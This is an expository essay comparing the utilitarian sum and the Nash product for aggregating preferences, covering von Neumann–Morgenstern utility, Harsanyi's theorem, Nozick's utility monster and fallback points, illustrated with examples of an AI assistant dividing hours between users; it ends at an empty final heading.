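# Utility monsters and preference intensity: adding utilities versus multiplying them

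## How preferences get numbers, and two rules for combining them

Preference aggregation means turning the preferences of several parties into a single decision. A party is anyone whose preferences the decision rule counts, such as a user, a group or, in some discussions, a digital mind. Governments face this task when they divide a budget, as do engineers when they share out road space or electricity. AI developers face it too, because one assistant may serve many users and one language model learns from many people who disagree. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, observe that standard training pools everyone's feedback, so the statistical fitting procedure settles conflicts without anyone having chosen a rule. They argue for choosing the rule openly.

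The economist Hervé Moulin considers three rules for combining utilities the most important. The utilitarian sum adds the parties' utilities, the Nash product multiplies them, and the egalitarian rule gives priority to whoever is worst off. Adding and multiplying differ most in how they treat preference intensity, meaning how much a party cares. Adding can give nearly everything to a party with very strong preferences, such as the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined "utility monster", which gains far more from any resource than others lose by giving it up. Multiplying removes that advantage, but only by ignoring whether one party needs something more than another does. Both results depend on what the utility numbers mean.

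### From choices between gambles to utility

Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. This ranking doesn't show whether coffee is nearly as good as tea or barely better than water. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to recover that information from choices between gambles. The person chooses between coffee for certain and a lottery that gives tea with probability p and water otherwise. The person takes the coffee when p is low and the lottery when p is high, and at some value in between finds the two equally good. If water has utility 0 and tea has utility 1, coffee's utility is that value of p. A value of 0.8 puts coffee four fifths of the way from water to tea.

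The method works only if the person's choices hang together. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, lists what this requires. The person can compare any two prospects, and the comparisons are transitive. A lottery between equally good prospects is exactly as good as either. For any three ranked prospects, some lottery over the best and the worst matches the middle one. Finally, replacing a prospect inside a lottery with an equally good one makes no difference. Anyone who meets these conditions has a utility function u that gives preferred prospects higher numbers and values a lottery at the average of its prizes, weighted by probability:

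u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B)

The 0 for water and the 1 for tea were arbitrary choices. If u describes a person's preferences, then so does au + b, for any positive a and any b. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise place their zeros differently and use degrees of different sizes. The ratio of one difference to another is the same on all the scales. On every scale that fits the tea drinker, the step from water to coffee is four times the step from coffee to tea. Gambles therefore measure one kind of intensity, how much a party cares about one thing relative to its own other preferences.

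These utility numbers do not measure how much one person cares compared with another. If a second person's gambles put coffee at 0.3, the first person does not necessarily want coffee more, because the range from 0 to 1 was a convention in both cases and the second person may care far more about drinks altogether. Judging one person's gain to be larger than another's is called an interpersonal comparison, and it requires evidence or an agreed convention from outside the two utility functions. Economists have long disagreed about whether anything can provide a basis for such comparisons. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts that Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that interpersonal comparison "has no meaning", while John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people can make it meaningfully.

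### The sum and the product

Write uᵢ for the utility that party i gets from an outcome. The utilitarian sum picks the outcome with the highest value of

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

The Nash product needs one more ingredient, a fallback point, which is the outcome from which the rule measures gains. If party i's utility there is dᵢ, the rule picks, among outcomes that leave nobody below the fallback, the one with the highest value of

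(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

An AI assistant has 100 hours of work to divide between two users, Ada and Ben. The fallback is that neither gets any hours. Each extra hour helps a user less than the one before, and each user would be indifferent between 25 hours for certain and a coin toss between all 100 hours and none. The square root of the hours works as a utility for these preferences, because the toss is worth half of √100, which is 5, and √25 is also 5. If both users have this utility function, adding utilities and multiplying them both lead to 50 hours each.

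Multiplying Ben's utilities by 3, or adding 10 to all of them, doesn't change his preferences, but some of the decisions change, as this table of hours for Ada and hours for Ben shows.

| Ben's utility | Sum | Product of utilities, zero held fixed | Product of gains over the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| √hours | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 3 × √hours | 10 and 90 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
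| √hours + 10 | 50 and 50 | 75 and 25 | 50 and 50 |

Tripling Ben's utilities moves the division with the largest sum from an even split to 10 and 90. It also triples the product at every division, so the division with the largest product stays the same. Adding 10 to Ben's utilities raises the sum equally at every division and so doesn't change which one is best. But if the product keeps its old zero, Ben now appears well off before he has received anything, and the product is largest when most of the hours go to Ada. The sum's best division is thus unaffected by a shift in any one party's zero, but can change with that party's unit. Changing the unit doesn't affect the best division under the product with a fixed zero, a property called scale invariance, but shifting the zero can. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) treats these as characteristic properties of the two rules, with independence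 of the zero essentially singling out the sum.

Subtracting dᵢ also keeps the product unchanged when a constant is added to all of one party's utilities. If Ben's utilities all rise by 10, his utility at the fallback rises by 10 as well, and the two changes cancel. Someone must still choose the fallback outcome, and a different choice can change the division. The sum instead needs a common unit, which designers sometimes supply by normalisation, rescaling each party's utilities to a shared standard before adding them.

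Logarithms show how close the two rules are. As long as every gain is positive,

ln[(u₁ − d₁) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)] = ln(u₁ − d₁) + … + ln(uₙ − dₙ)

Choosing the outcome with the highest product of gains is the same as choosing the one with the highest sum of their logarithms, because the logarithm of a number rises whenever the number does. If a change of unit triples Ben's numbers, his logarithm rises by ln 3 at every outcome, so the choice stays the same. Whether a move increases the product depends on the percentage changes in the gains rather than the absolute amounts. A move that raises Ada's gain by 10 percent and cuts Ben's by 5 percent increases the product, however large Ben's 5 percent may be in any unit.

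The logarithm also falls without limit as a gain approaches zero. Maximizing the product therefore never leaves a party at the fallback if some available outcome benefits everyone. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half a population assigns three options the values 1, ½ and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, ½ and 1. The two groups' utilities sum to 1 for every option, so adding them gives a three-way tie. Their product is 0 for either extreme and ¼ for the middle option, so multiplying them selects the compromise.

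### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

Harsanyi offered a reason to add that does not start from utilitarian ethics. Imagine a social observer who ranks lotteries on everyone's behalf. The observer's choices meet the same gambling conditions as those of the parties, and whenever all the parties are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state it, is that the observer's utility v must then be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities plus a constant:

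v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b

If the observer also sides with any party whose preference no other party opposes, there are positive weights that fit.

A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies this to a powerful AI that serves all of humanity. (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that such an AI act on what people would want after reflection.) The post argues that people who dislike adding utilities should accept it, since any other rule might lead the AI to a choice that is worse for everyone.

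That warning depends on the premise that the AI itself meets the gambling conditions, and the Nash product does not. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two players can coordinate on an outcome that pays them 4 and 1 or on one that pays 2 and 2, and they get nothing if they fail to coordinate. The sum is 5 for the first outcome and 4 for the second, while the product is 4 for both. A fair coin toss between them gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5. So the product ranks the coin toss above two outcomes that it ranks as equal, which the gambling conditions forbid. After the coin has landed, the rule would rank another toss above accepting the result.

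This is a real problem for an agent that has to act consistently over time, but it is a different fault from choosing what everyone opposes. If every party prefers one lottery to another, the product of their expected utilities always ranks that lottery higher, provided every party stays above the fallback.

There are also reasons to give up the premise. A commenter on the post describes two agents, one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into staples. Each has a 30 percent chance of winning a fight. Only a lottery between the two outcomes leaves both better off than fighting would, but an AI that meets the gambling conditions can never strictly prefer that lottery to both outcomes. Fleurbaey and Mongin also acknowledge the economist Peter Diamond's 1967 objection that the conditions are questionable for a social observer even if they suit individuals.

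The economist Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but rejected the ethical reading, arguing that Harsanyi had proved "primarily a representation theorem". Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities summarise how people choose between gambles, whereas a utilitarian wants to add up welfare, which the theorem does not independently measure. John Weymark made the objection more precise by noting that another increasing function of the same utilities would represent the same rankings equally well, and the observer's formula would then no longer be a plain sum.

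Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by supplying the missing measure. They start with an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by adding independent welfare numbers, and they assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Under further technical assumptions, they prove that the welfare numbers must be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so the two quantities that Sen distinguished are the same. The argument works for someone who already accepts that welfare numbers can be added. Fleurbaey and Mongin offer it as an answer to Sen, not as a foundation for utilitarianism.

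Neither the theorem nor the reply determines the weights. Tripling Ben's utilities and dividing his weight by 3 produces the same ranking, and an observer can justify 50 hours each, 10 and 90, or any other division that gives both users something by varying the weights. One participant in the forum discussion proposes handling a utility monster by multiplying its utility by a small coefficient. This works formally, but choosing the coefficient requires an interpersonal comparison, and Harsanyi's premises don't specify how to make one.

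### From Nash's bargainers to a rule for society

Nash arrived at the product by answering a narrower question, which was what two people who can cooperate in more than one way should each expect from a bargain. He set both utilities to zero for the case where they don't cooperate, which left the unit of each person's scale arbitrary. He then required that no available agreement be better for both people than the solution, that a symmetric situation give them equal gains, and that the solution stay the same when other options are removed.

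These requirements imply choosing the agreement with the highest product of gains. The two units can be chosen so that this agreement has gains of (1, 1). No available agreement can then have gains that total more than 2, because a lottery between (1, 1) and a small chance of that agreement would have a product above the maximum of 1. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a symmetric square with one side along the line where gains total 2. If the whole square were available, symmetry and efficiency would select (1, 1), and removing the unavailable points doesn't change that choice. With these units, (1, 1) also has the highest sum, so in such a bargain the Nash product picks the same point as a weighted sum whose weights depend on the options available.

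In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter without money. Under his solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so maximizing the sum instead would leave it with Bill. Their gains would then be 14 and 4, which raises the sum from 17 to 18 but lowers the product to 56. Nash notes that the utility numbers are arbitrary, and doubling all of Jack's would not change the Nash solution.

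Nash used the formula to describe a bargain between rational people of equal skill. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura turned it into a rule for ranking the states of a whole society. They replaced the failed negotiation with a distinguished alternative that is, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* quotes them, "one of the worst states for all individuals that we may imagine", such as the death of every member of society. Bill or Jack could bring about Nash's fallback by walking away, but Kaneko and Nakamura's is a reference point that nobody would choose.

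### What a fixed benchmark makes possible

Later theory puts both rules in one framework, which classifies rules by the changes of scale that should leave the decision unchanged. In *Welfarist Control Design*, written for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) impose three conditions. The Pareto condition requires that an outcome better for everyone ranks higher. Independence requires that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the parties' utilities at those two, and continuity ensures that small errors in the utilities do not overturn a ranking. If all parties share a common unit but each has its own zero, only weighted sums meet these conditions. If each party also has its own unit, only dictatorship does, meaning that the ranking follows one party.

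The second result makes sense because, when only two outcomes are considered, choosing a new zero and unit for Ada's scale can turn her two utilities into any other two numbers in the same order. All information about intensity is then lost, and Arrow had already shown that orderings alone support no rule but dictatorship under conditions of this kind. Adding a third outcome as a fixed benchmark restores some of this information, because Ada's gain over the benchmark from one outcome, divided by her gain from another, is the same on every scale. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* that the benchmark makes trade-offs between people possible because each person's improvements are compared only with that person's own benchmark.

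Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, give the exact statement. They weaken independence so that the ranking of two outcomes may also depend on utilities at one fixed benchmark, which no party prefers to any other outcome. With no interpersonal comparison, the Nash product is then the only rule that meets the Pareto condition and this partial form of independence:

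(u₁ − d₁)^c₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^c₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^cₙ

Like Harsanyi's weights, the exponents c₁ to cₙ are not fixed until a further condition of equal treatment makes them equal. They can instead represent entitlements. Shilov and colleagues apply the rule to farmers who share irrigation water, with each farmer's water rights as the exponent and no water as the benchmark. Each farmer then receives water in proportion to those rights, whatever a litre is worth on that farm. If Ada were entitled to twice as much of the assistant's time as Ben, exponents of 2 and 1 would give her about 67 of the 100 hours.

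The choice of rule depends on whether the designer can establish that people's utilities are in comparable units. Hall and colleagues give the example of a grid operator who must cut back the output of people with solar panels. If everyone has the same rooftop system and tariff, a lost kilowatt-hour plausibly costs each person the same, and the operator can minimise the total loss. If their costs differ and the operator cannot verify them, the defensible choice is to maximise the product of their utilities, measured relative to complete shutdown. Shilov and colleagues add that a designer who can compare utilities may still choose not to, for reasons of fairness. For example, a traffic controller may know how late each vehicle is running, but whether that delay should earn priority is still a political choice.

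## How one intense party can dominate a sum

If a designer puts everyone's utilities in comparable units and adds them, resources go wherever they produce the largest gains. The best-known objection to this comes from Nozick's short discussion of animals in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He examines a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Its holders would maximise the total happiness of all living beings, but would accept strict limits on what anyone may do to a human being for the sake of a larger total. Nozick calls these limits side constraints. A thoroughgoing utilitarian recognises none and counts people and animals together.

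Nozick uses the utility monster to argue against the idea that a larger total utility is enough to justify what people do to one another. The monster gains so much more than others lose that the total is highest if we are all "sacrificed in the monster's maw", which Nozick finds unacceptable. Essential Scholars (2022), in an introduction to Nozick, connects the example to the inviolability of persons, which makes no sense under a theory where all that matters is whether the good outweighs the bad.

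One complaint about the example is that people lose things that were already theirs. Another is that one being ends up with everything. Only the second applies to dividing an AI assistant's unassigned hours, because those hours belong to nobody. Some arithmetic shows when this complaint arises.

### What the next hour adds

Ada and Ben again share 100 hours of an assistant's work. Suppose that, on a scale the designer accepts as common to both, Ben gets k times as much utility as Ada from the same number of hours. The sum is highest when moving a little time from one user to the other would no longer raise it, so the division depends on what each would gain from the next hour, not on how happy they are overall.

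In the first case, each extra hour is worth as much as the last, so x hours are worth x to Ada and kx to Ben. An hour adds 1 to the total if Ada gets it and k if Ben does. If k is even slightly above 1, the largest total comes from giving Ben all 100 hours.

With √x for Ada and k√x for Ben, each extra hour is worth less than the one before. If Ada has a hours and Ben has b, a little more time adds utility at the rate 1/(2√a) for Ada and k/(2√b) for Ben. The two rates are equal when √b = k√a, so Ben gets k² hours for each of Ada's:

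Ben's share = k² / (1 + k²)

When k is 10, that is 100/101, or about 99 percent. If the utilities are instead log x and k log x, the marginal utilities are 1/a and k/b, which are equal when b = ka. Ben's share is then k/(1 + k), or about 91 percent when k is 10.

The value of each extra hour can fall even faster. If x hours are worth −1/x to Ada, the second hour is worth more to her than all the later ones combined. If Ben's utility from any given number of hours is k times Ada's, he gets √k/(1 + √k) of the time. This table shows Ben's hours out of 100 in all four cases.

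| k | Value x | Value √x | Value log x | Value −1/x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 67 | 59 |
| 3 | 100 | 90 | 75 | 63 |
| 10 | 100 | 99 | 91 | 76 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.99 | 99 | 91 |

Diminishing returns reduce Ben's share, but in every column it still approaches the whole as k rises, whether k is accurate or exaggerated. Ada gets only one hour when k is about 10 with square roots, 99 with logarithms and 9,801 with −1/x.

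Ben's share shrinks as more users compete with him. If he is k times as efficient as each of n users like Ada, he gets k²/(k² + n) of the hours when utility grows with the square root of hours, and k/(k + n) when it grows with the logarithm. If he is ten times as efficient as each of 99 others, he gets about half the hours with square roots and about 9 percent with logarithms. If each extra hour is worth as much as the last, he still gets all of them.

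### Whether anyone could be so efficient

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, replied that nobody can picture a being like Nozick's. If several billion people lived on starvation rations while the monster had everything else, a small fraction of its resources would relieve an enormous amount of misery, so this arrangement could maximize total utility only if the monster's life were millions of times as good as that of anyone we know. Parfit compared the gap to the one between the best human lives and the lives of barely conscious creatures. He called the monster a deep impossibility, meaning that it would require a major change in the laws of nature. He still allowed that such a case could partly test a moral principle, but in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986) he held that a case we cannot imagine is no test at all.

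The formulas support Parfit about domination on a world scale. With square-root utilities, a party that gets 99 percent of a resource shared with eight billion others must be about 890,000 times as efficient as each of them. But with only one other user, a party needs to be just three times as efficient (k = 3) to get 90 percent, and we can easily imagine one user getting three times as much out of an hour as another.

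Parfit worried that a large enough population can dominate a sum just as the monster's intensity does. If ten billion people have excellent lives with 100 units of happiness each, their total is a trillion units. A population of more than a trillion has a larger total even if each life contains only 1 unit and is barely worth living, with nothing in it but what Parfit called "muzak and potatoes". He named this result the Repugnant Conclusion and called the huge population "another Utility Monster". He thought it a better test than Nozick's because we can imagine a drab life and a very large number of them, and only a shortage of resources would prevent there being so many.

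Stroppa, in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, denies that the two cases differ in this respect. It is unclear why the laws of nature should cap anyone's welfare, and people are no better at picturing trillions of lives than at picturing one superb life. In both cases they can still judge that no amount would be enough. Stroppa also changes Nozick's example so that nobody suffers for the monster's sake, by comparing a world of a hundred billion people with excellent lives to a world containing only the monster. If the monster's welfare is high enough, its world has both the larger total and the larger average, since the average there is just the monster's own welfare. Averaging welfare instead of adding it therefore doesn't stop the monster from dominating when the decision affects who will exist.

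An upper limit on one being's welfare would block this result whenever the larger population's total exceeds that limit. Stroppa is unconvinced that any argument has established such a limit, and notes that on some views, someone with an ordinary good life could become a utility monster just by living long enough, provided each further year is worth as much as the last.

### Accepting the verdict

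Some utilitarians answer that if the gains are real, the monster should have the resources. Parfit suggests they might argue that the being Nozick calls a monster would be more like a god, and that in its presence our belief in our right to equality with it might waver, just as we do not think lower animals have a right to equality with us. According to *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals* (Milburn, 2017), Nozick himself was explicitly open to the idea that extraterrestrials might stand above persons and warrant different treatment.

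The forum post *Humans are utility monsters* argues that people already treat animals as if a utility monster's interests should prevail. In its example, the monster has a greater capacity for pleasure because its brain is more developed, and a million lesser minds surround it. Nine billion copies of this arrangement would resemble the Earth, with its nine billion people and, by the post's rough count, 10¹⁵ ants. Nobody planning a hydroelectric dam adds up the losses to the squirrels in the valley. The post concludes that philosophers who find the monster repugnant don't object to the arrangement when they are the monsters.

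This shows an inconsistency, but people could resolve it in either direction. Nozick had already made the comparison. Right after the sentence about the monster's maw, he supposes that people are "utility devourers" with respect to animals. He took this as a reason to think animals deserve more protection than a sum would give them. He thought the pleasure Americans get from meat does not justify eating it, and Milburn points out that Nozick rejected utilitarianism as a complete theory even for animals.

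The treatment of squirrels is also not good evidence that people accept what a sum implies. By the post's own account, modern societies give the well-being of other species a weight of roughly zero, whereas a utilitarian would count every squirrel and might cancel the dam. The total could even go against humanity. The post gives a figure of perhaps 10²⁰ animals, including nematodes, or about 11 billion for each person. People's interests then outweigh the rest only if the average person has more than 11 billion times as much at stake as the average animal.

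In the comments below the post, one reader accepts the verdict. This reader defines a "utility monster" as a being whose happiness they value more than a billion human lives, so by definition they would want to make the sacrifice. Another commenter explains that this doesn't settle the matter. Someone who would let several strangers die to save their own mother simply cares that much more about her, and there is nothing paradoxical about that. But Nozick's objection concerns a social morality, whose requirements also apply to people who don't share the monster's preferences or love the monster.

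The same commenter warns that a calculation with a drastic conclusion does drastic harm if it contains a mistake. In the square-root example, if the designer believes that k is 10 but Ben is really no more efficient than Ada, the total is 23 percent below the best possible, and Ada loses 86 percent of the utility she should have had. If k really is 10 and the designer assumes 1, the total again falls short by 23 percent, but Ben loses only 29 percent of his utility. Accepting the verdict "if the gains are real" therefore requires a good deal of confidence that they are.

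### A monster in agony

*A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021) sorts the imagined creatures into kinds and judges some of them probably acceptable. In *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a detailed case for one kind. He first sets aside the complaints that utilitarianism demands too much and that it violates rights, since many other examples would illustrate those equally well. This leaves the apparent absurdity of letting one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's combined.

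Chappell agrees with Parfit that a life of such enormous positive value is hard to conceive, and he doubts that a long life would provide it. He argues that it would be irrational to give up fifty more good years for a coin toss between a hundred more and instant death. The second fifty years must therefore add less value than the first, perhaps because a normal lifespan is long enough for a person's main projects. The badness of suffering has no such limit, so a being that cannot die and is in agony at every moment of an extremely long life can have an arbitrarily large amount at stake.

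Chappell then imagines a large pile of resources that nobody yet owns. Anything that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this negative utility monster a year of torturous agony. Maximizing the sum of utilities means giving the monster everything, which Chappell finds very plausibly correct. He also considers taking resources that people already hold, even if those people die as a result. In this case, humanity is about to end anyway, and could either enjoy its last few years or give them up to relieve the monster. He grants that this sacrifice is much less obviously right but still defends it, and suspects that reluctance to make it reflects an unjustified preference for whoever holds the resources now.

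Chappell offers two explanations of why Nozick's monster nonetheless seems so much worse than Chappell's. Readers told about unlimited happiness may picture a being only somewhat happier than themselves, and rightly judge that feeding everyone to it would lower the total. Or they may share the prioritarian intuition that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Nozick's monster starts from a neutral or happy position, whereas Chappell's is the worst-off individual in existence.

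The second explanation supports the verdict more than it supports adding utilities. The sum ignores each party's starting level, so two monsters with the same gains receive the same treatment, even if one starts in bliss and the other in agony. Anyone who would help only the one in agony is responding to a difference that the sum leaves out. Chappell thinks utilitarians can accommodate this intuition, either by treating prioritarianism as a minor variant of their view or by explaining the intuition as a useful rule of thumb. He also notes the philosopher Theron Pummer's warning that priority for the worst off could create its own monster, someone so badly off that the slightest relief for them would justify great harm to everyone else.

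Some people may object to one party taking everything, even when that party is the worst off. In a case a referee put to Chappell, the monster's well-being is −220 and nine others are at −200. Each of ten available units of a resource can relieve either two points of the monster's suffering or one point of someone else's. Giving all ten to the monster relieves 20 points and leaves everyone at −200. Giving everyone one unit relieves only 11 points and leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199, but some people may prefer it because everybody gets something. Chappell replies that treating people identically is unfair when their needs differ, though he admits he could be wrong about the case.

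### The reply that there is no common scale

Choices between gambles cannot alone show that Ben cares ten times as much as Ada does, so people who start from von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities often dismiss the utility monster as a confusion. That objection doesn't apply to Nozick's own example, because he was targeting a theory about happiness whose defenders believe that one being can have more of it than another.

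It also doesn't help a designer who intends to add preferences, because the choice of units can turn an ordinary party into a utility monster. Suppose that, as before, x hours are worth √x to Ada, so each extra hour is worth less to her than the last, while Ben has a long, uniform task and values every hour equally. We can't tell from this which of them cares more. The designer has to set some benefit to Ada equal to some benefit to Ben, and three ways of doing so lead to three different divisions of the 100 hours.

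| What the designer treats as equally valuable to both | Ada's hours | Ben's hours |
|---|---|---|
| The first hour | 0.25 | 99.75 |
| All 100 hours | 25 | 75 |
| The hundredth hour | 99.5 | 0.5 |

Ben is the utility monster on the first scale and Ada on the third, although neither has changed their preferences or said how strong those preferences are.

A designer who dislikes all three results could choose units that give each user 50 hours. On that scale, Ada's next hour is worth more than Ben's until she has 50, and less after that. If the assistant later has only 40 hours to give, Ada gets all of them, and if it has 1,000, Ben gets 950. The designer could restore an even split by changing the units each time the total changes, but would no longer be adding utilities on one common scale.

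## What the Nash product ignores and what still moves it

The Nash product needs no common unit. Suppose a designer multiplies all of party i's utilities, including the one at the fallback, by a positive constant cᵢ. Then

(c₁u₁ − c₁d₁) × … × (cₙuₙ − cₙdₙ) = (c₁ × … × cₙ) × (u₁ − d₁) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Multiplying each person's utilities by a positive constant multiplies the product for every outcome by the same amount, so the outcome with the highest product doesn't change. A utility monster whose utilities are a million times as large as anyone else's gets what it would get if they were divided by a million.

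The Nash product still reflects how much a party cares about one thing relative to its own other preferences. It discards only the comparison of intensity between parties, though people often say it discards preference intensity altogether.

### Trading one issue for another

An assistant has a morning session and an evening session to offer, and each goes to either Ada or Ben. Ada values the morning at 9 and the evening at 1, while Ben values them at 4 and 6. The fallback is no session, which is worth 0 to both. The last two columns show the results when Ada's numbers are divided by ten.

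| Morning | Evening | Ada | Ben | Sum | Product | New sum | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Ada | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ada | Ben | 9 | 6 | 15 | 54 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Ben | Ada | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Ben | Ben | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At first, both rules give Ada the morning and Ben the evening. If Ada's numbers are divided by ten, the sum rule gives Ben both sessions. The product rule still gives Ada the morning and Ben the evening, because every product falls to a tenth of its old value and their ranking stays the same.

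The ratio between a user's own two numbers still affects the result. Suppose Ben also prefers the morning, valuing it at 6 and the evening at 4. Ada still gets the morning, because 9 × 4 is more than 1 × 6. If she valued the morning at 5.5 and the evening at 4.5, Ben would get it, because 4.5 × 6 is more than 5.5 × 4. Ada ranks the sessions in the same order both times, so a rule that used only rankings would treat the two cases alike.

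This kind of intensity affects the result only when the parties have something to trade. If the morning is the only session and Ada gets it with probability p, the product is 9p × 4(1 − p), or 36p(1 − p), which is highest when p is ½. The same p would be best for any other pair of positive values. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, draw the same distinction for a person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as the parties and use the person's confidence in each theory as its exponent in the product. If a choice matters more to one theory than that theory's other choices do, this can affect the result, but only when there are more than two options.

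The outcome under the product therefore depends on which decisions the designer groups together. If the assistant settles the two sessions separately, maximizing the product means tossing a coin for each, and Ada and Ben each have an expected utility of 5. If it settles them together, they get 9 and 6. Maximizing the sum leads to the same choices either way.

In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is torn between two moral theories. The donation matters much more on one, and the killing matters much more on the other. On a scale from −10 to 10, the best combination of choices scores 9 on both theories, and Jenny would choose it by maximizing the product. If she applies the product to each choice separately, she tosses a coin both times,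 and the expected score is 0 on both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious fault, because nobody can put all their decisions into a single calculation and any smaller grouping is arbitrary.

### An efficiency measure that survives rescaling

Scale invariance also matters when measuring the welfare lost because everyone acts independently. This loss is often measured by the price of anarchy, which is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare at the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is an outcome from which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, give an example with two players. Tripling one player's payoffs doesn't change the equilibrium, but it raises the price of anarchy from 3/2 to 13/8 if welfare is the sum of the payoffs. If welfare is their product,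 the price of anarchy stays at 9/4.

A prisoner's dilemma reproduces these figures. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 1. At the equilibrium both defect, for a sum of 4, while mutual cooperation gives the best sum, 6. Tripling player 1's payoffs is a change of unit, but it makes player 1 exploiting player 2 the social optimum, with a sum of 12 + 1 = 13 compared with 9 + 3 = 12 for mutual cooperation.

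Engineers also use the price of anarchy as a target when they design tolls, so an arbitrary choice of unit can affect the toll. The invariant measure avoids this, but 9/4 is not the true loss from acting independently either. Shilov and colleagues say that nobody can fully understand that loss without comparing utilities between people.

Without such comparisons, only ratios of gains are meaningful, and calculating them requires a zero point. A rise from 2 to 3 is a 50% increase if the baseline is 0, but a doubling if the baseline is 1. Shilov and colleagues set the baseline at the outcome where nobody gets any resources. In other settings, the right baseline is much less obvious.

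### How the fallback moves the split

Suppose two parties divide one unit of something, and each party's utility equals its share. If party 1 gets x and party 2 gets the rest, the product of gains is

(x − d₁) × (1 − x − d₂)

Its slope is 1 + d₁ − d₂ − 2x, which is zero at the maximum, so

x = (1 + d₁ − d₂) / 2

If the parties have equal fallbacks, each gets half. If party 1 has a fallback of 0.4 and party 2 has 0, party 1 gets 0.7, because each party gets its fallback plus half of the remaining 0.6. Raising a party's fallback by 0.1 raises its share by 0.05 and lowers the other's by the same amount.

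The shape of a party's preferences also affects the split. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes two agents dividing a pie, both with a fallback utility of 0. One values its share x at x, and the other values the remainder at √(1 − x). The product x√(1 − x) is highest when x is 2/3, so the second agent gets a third of the pie. It gets most of its possible utility from that third, so it has less to gain from holding out for more.

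The ability to hold out matters in a bargain. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that when two agents take turns making offers, the split approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. It is less clear why a designer who wants to be fair should imitate that split. Ada might get 70 of an assistant's 100 hours just because she could get the equivalent of 40 hours elsewhere, while Ben, who has no alternative, gets 30.

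The philosopher John Rawls objected to Nash bargaining as an account of justice. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes his view that distributing "to persons according to their threat advantage" is not the basis of political justice. Rawls thought a fair agreement must remove the bargaining advantages people have gained through history and accident.

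The objection is strongest when the fallback reflects power. But if Ada has already paid for 40 hours, a fallback of 40 is what she is owed, and few people would call it a threat.

Moehler's *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice* (2010) proposes a rule that first brings anyone below a minimum standard of living up to that level, then applies the Nash solution from there. If party 2 needs 0.3 to live on, the fallbacks become 0.4 and 0.3, and party 2's share rises from 0.3 to 0.45. Moehler argues that rational people would choose this rule if they didn't know what their place in society would be.

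The protection fails when resources are scarcest. If both parties start below their minimums and there isn't enough for both to reach them, Moehler returns to the ordinary Nash solution. With minimums of 0.5 and 0.6 and the original fallbacks, party 1 gets 0.7, more than it needs, and party 2 gets half of what it needs.

*Justice as Optimific Bargaining* goes further and has the bargainers use a moral rule to choose their fallbacks, which then serve as rights that equalise their bargaining power. Equal fallbacks cancel in the formula above, so each party gets half. But the moral rule then settles most of the question of fairness before the Nash product is applied.

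### When a party cannot gain

The product also works only when everyone can gain. If no available outcome is better for Ben than his fallback, his gain is zero at every outcome he would accept, and so is the product. The rule then can't choose among those outcomes. The designer can leave Ben out of the product and require only that he not lose, but this gives him a veto over any outcome even slightly worse for him than his fallback.

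If the fallbacks add up to more than there is to share, no outcome gives every party at least its fallback. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) requires that such an outcome exist before the problem can be posed. A program that skips this check can go wrong without warning, because two losses multiply to a positive number. With fallbacks of 0.7 and 0.5, the formula gives party 1 a share of 0.6 and party 2 a share of 0.4. Each has lost 0.1, and the product is 0.01, the same as if each had gained 0.1.

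### Choosing a fallback for an AI

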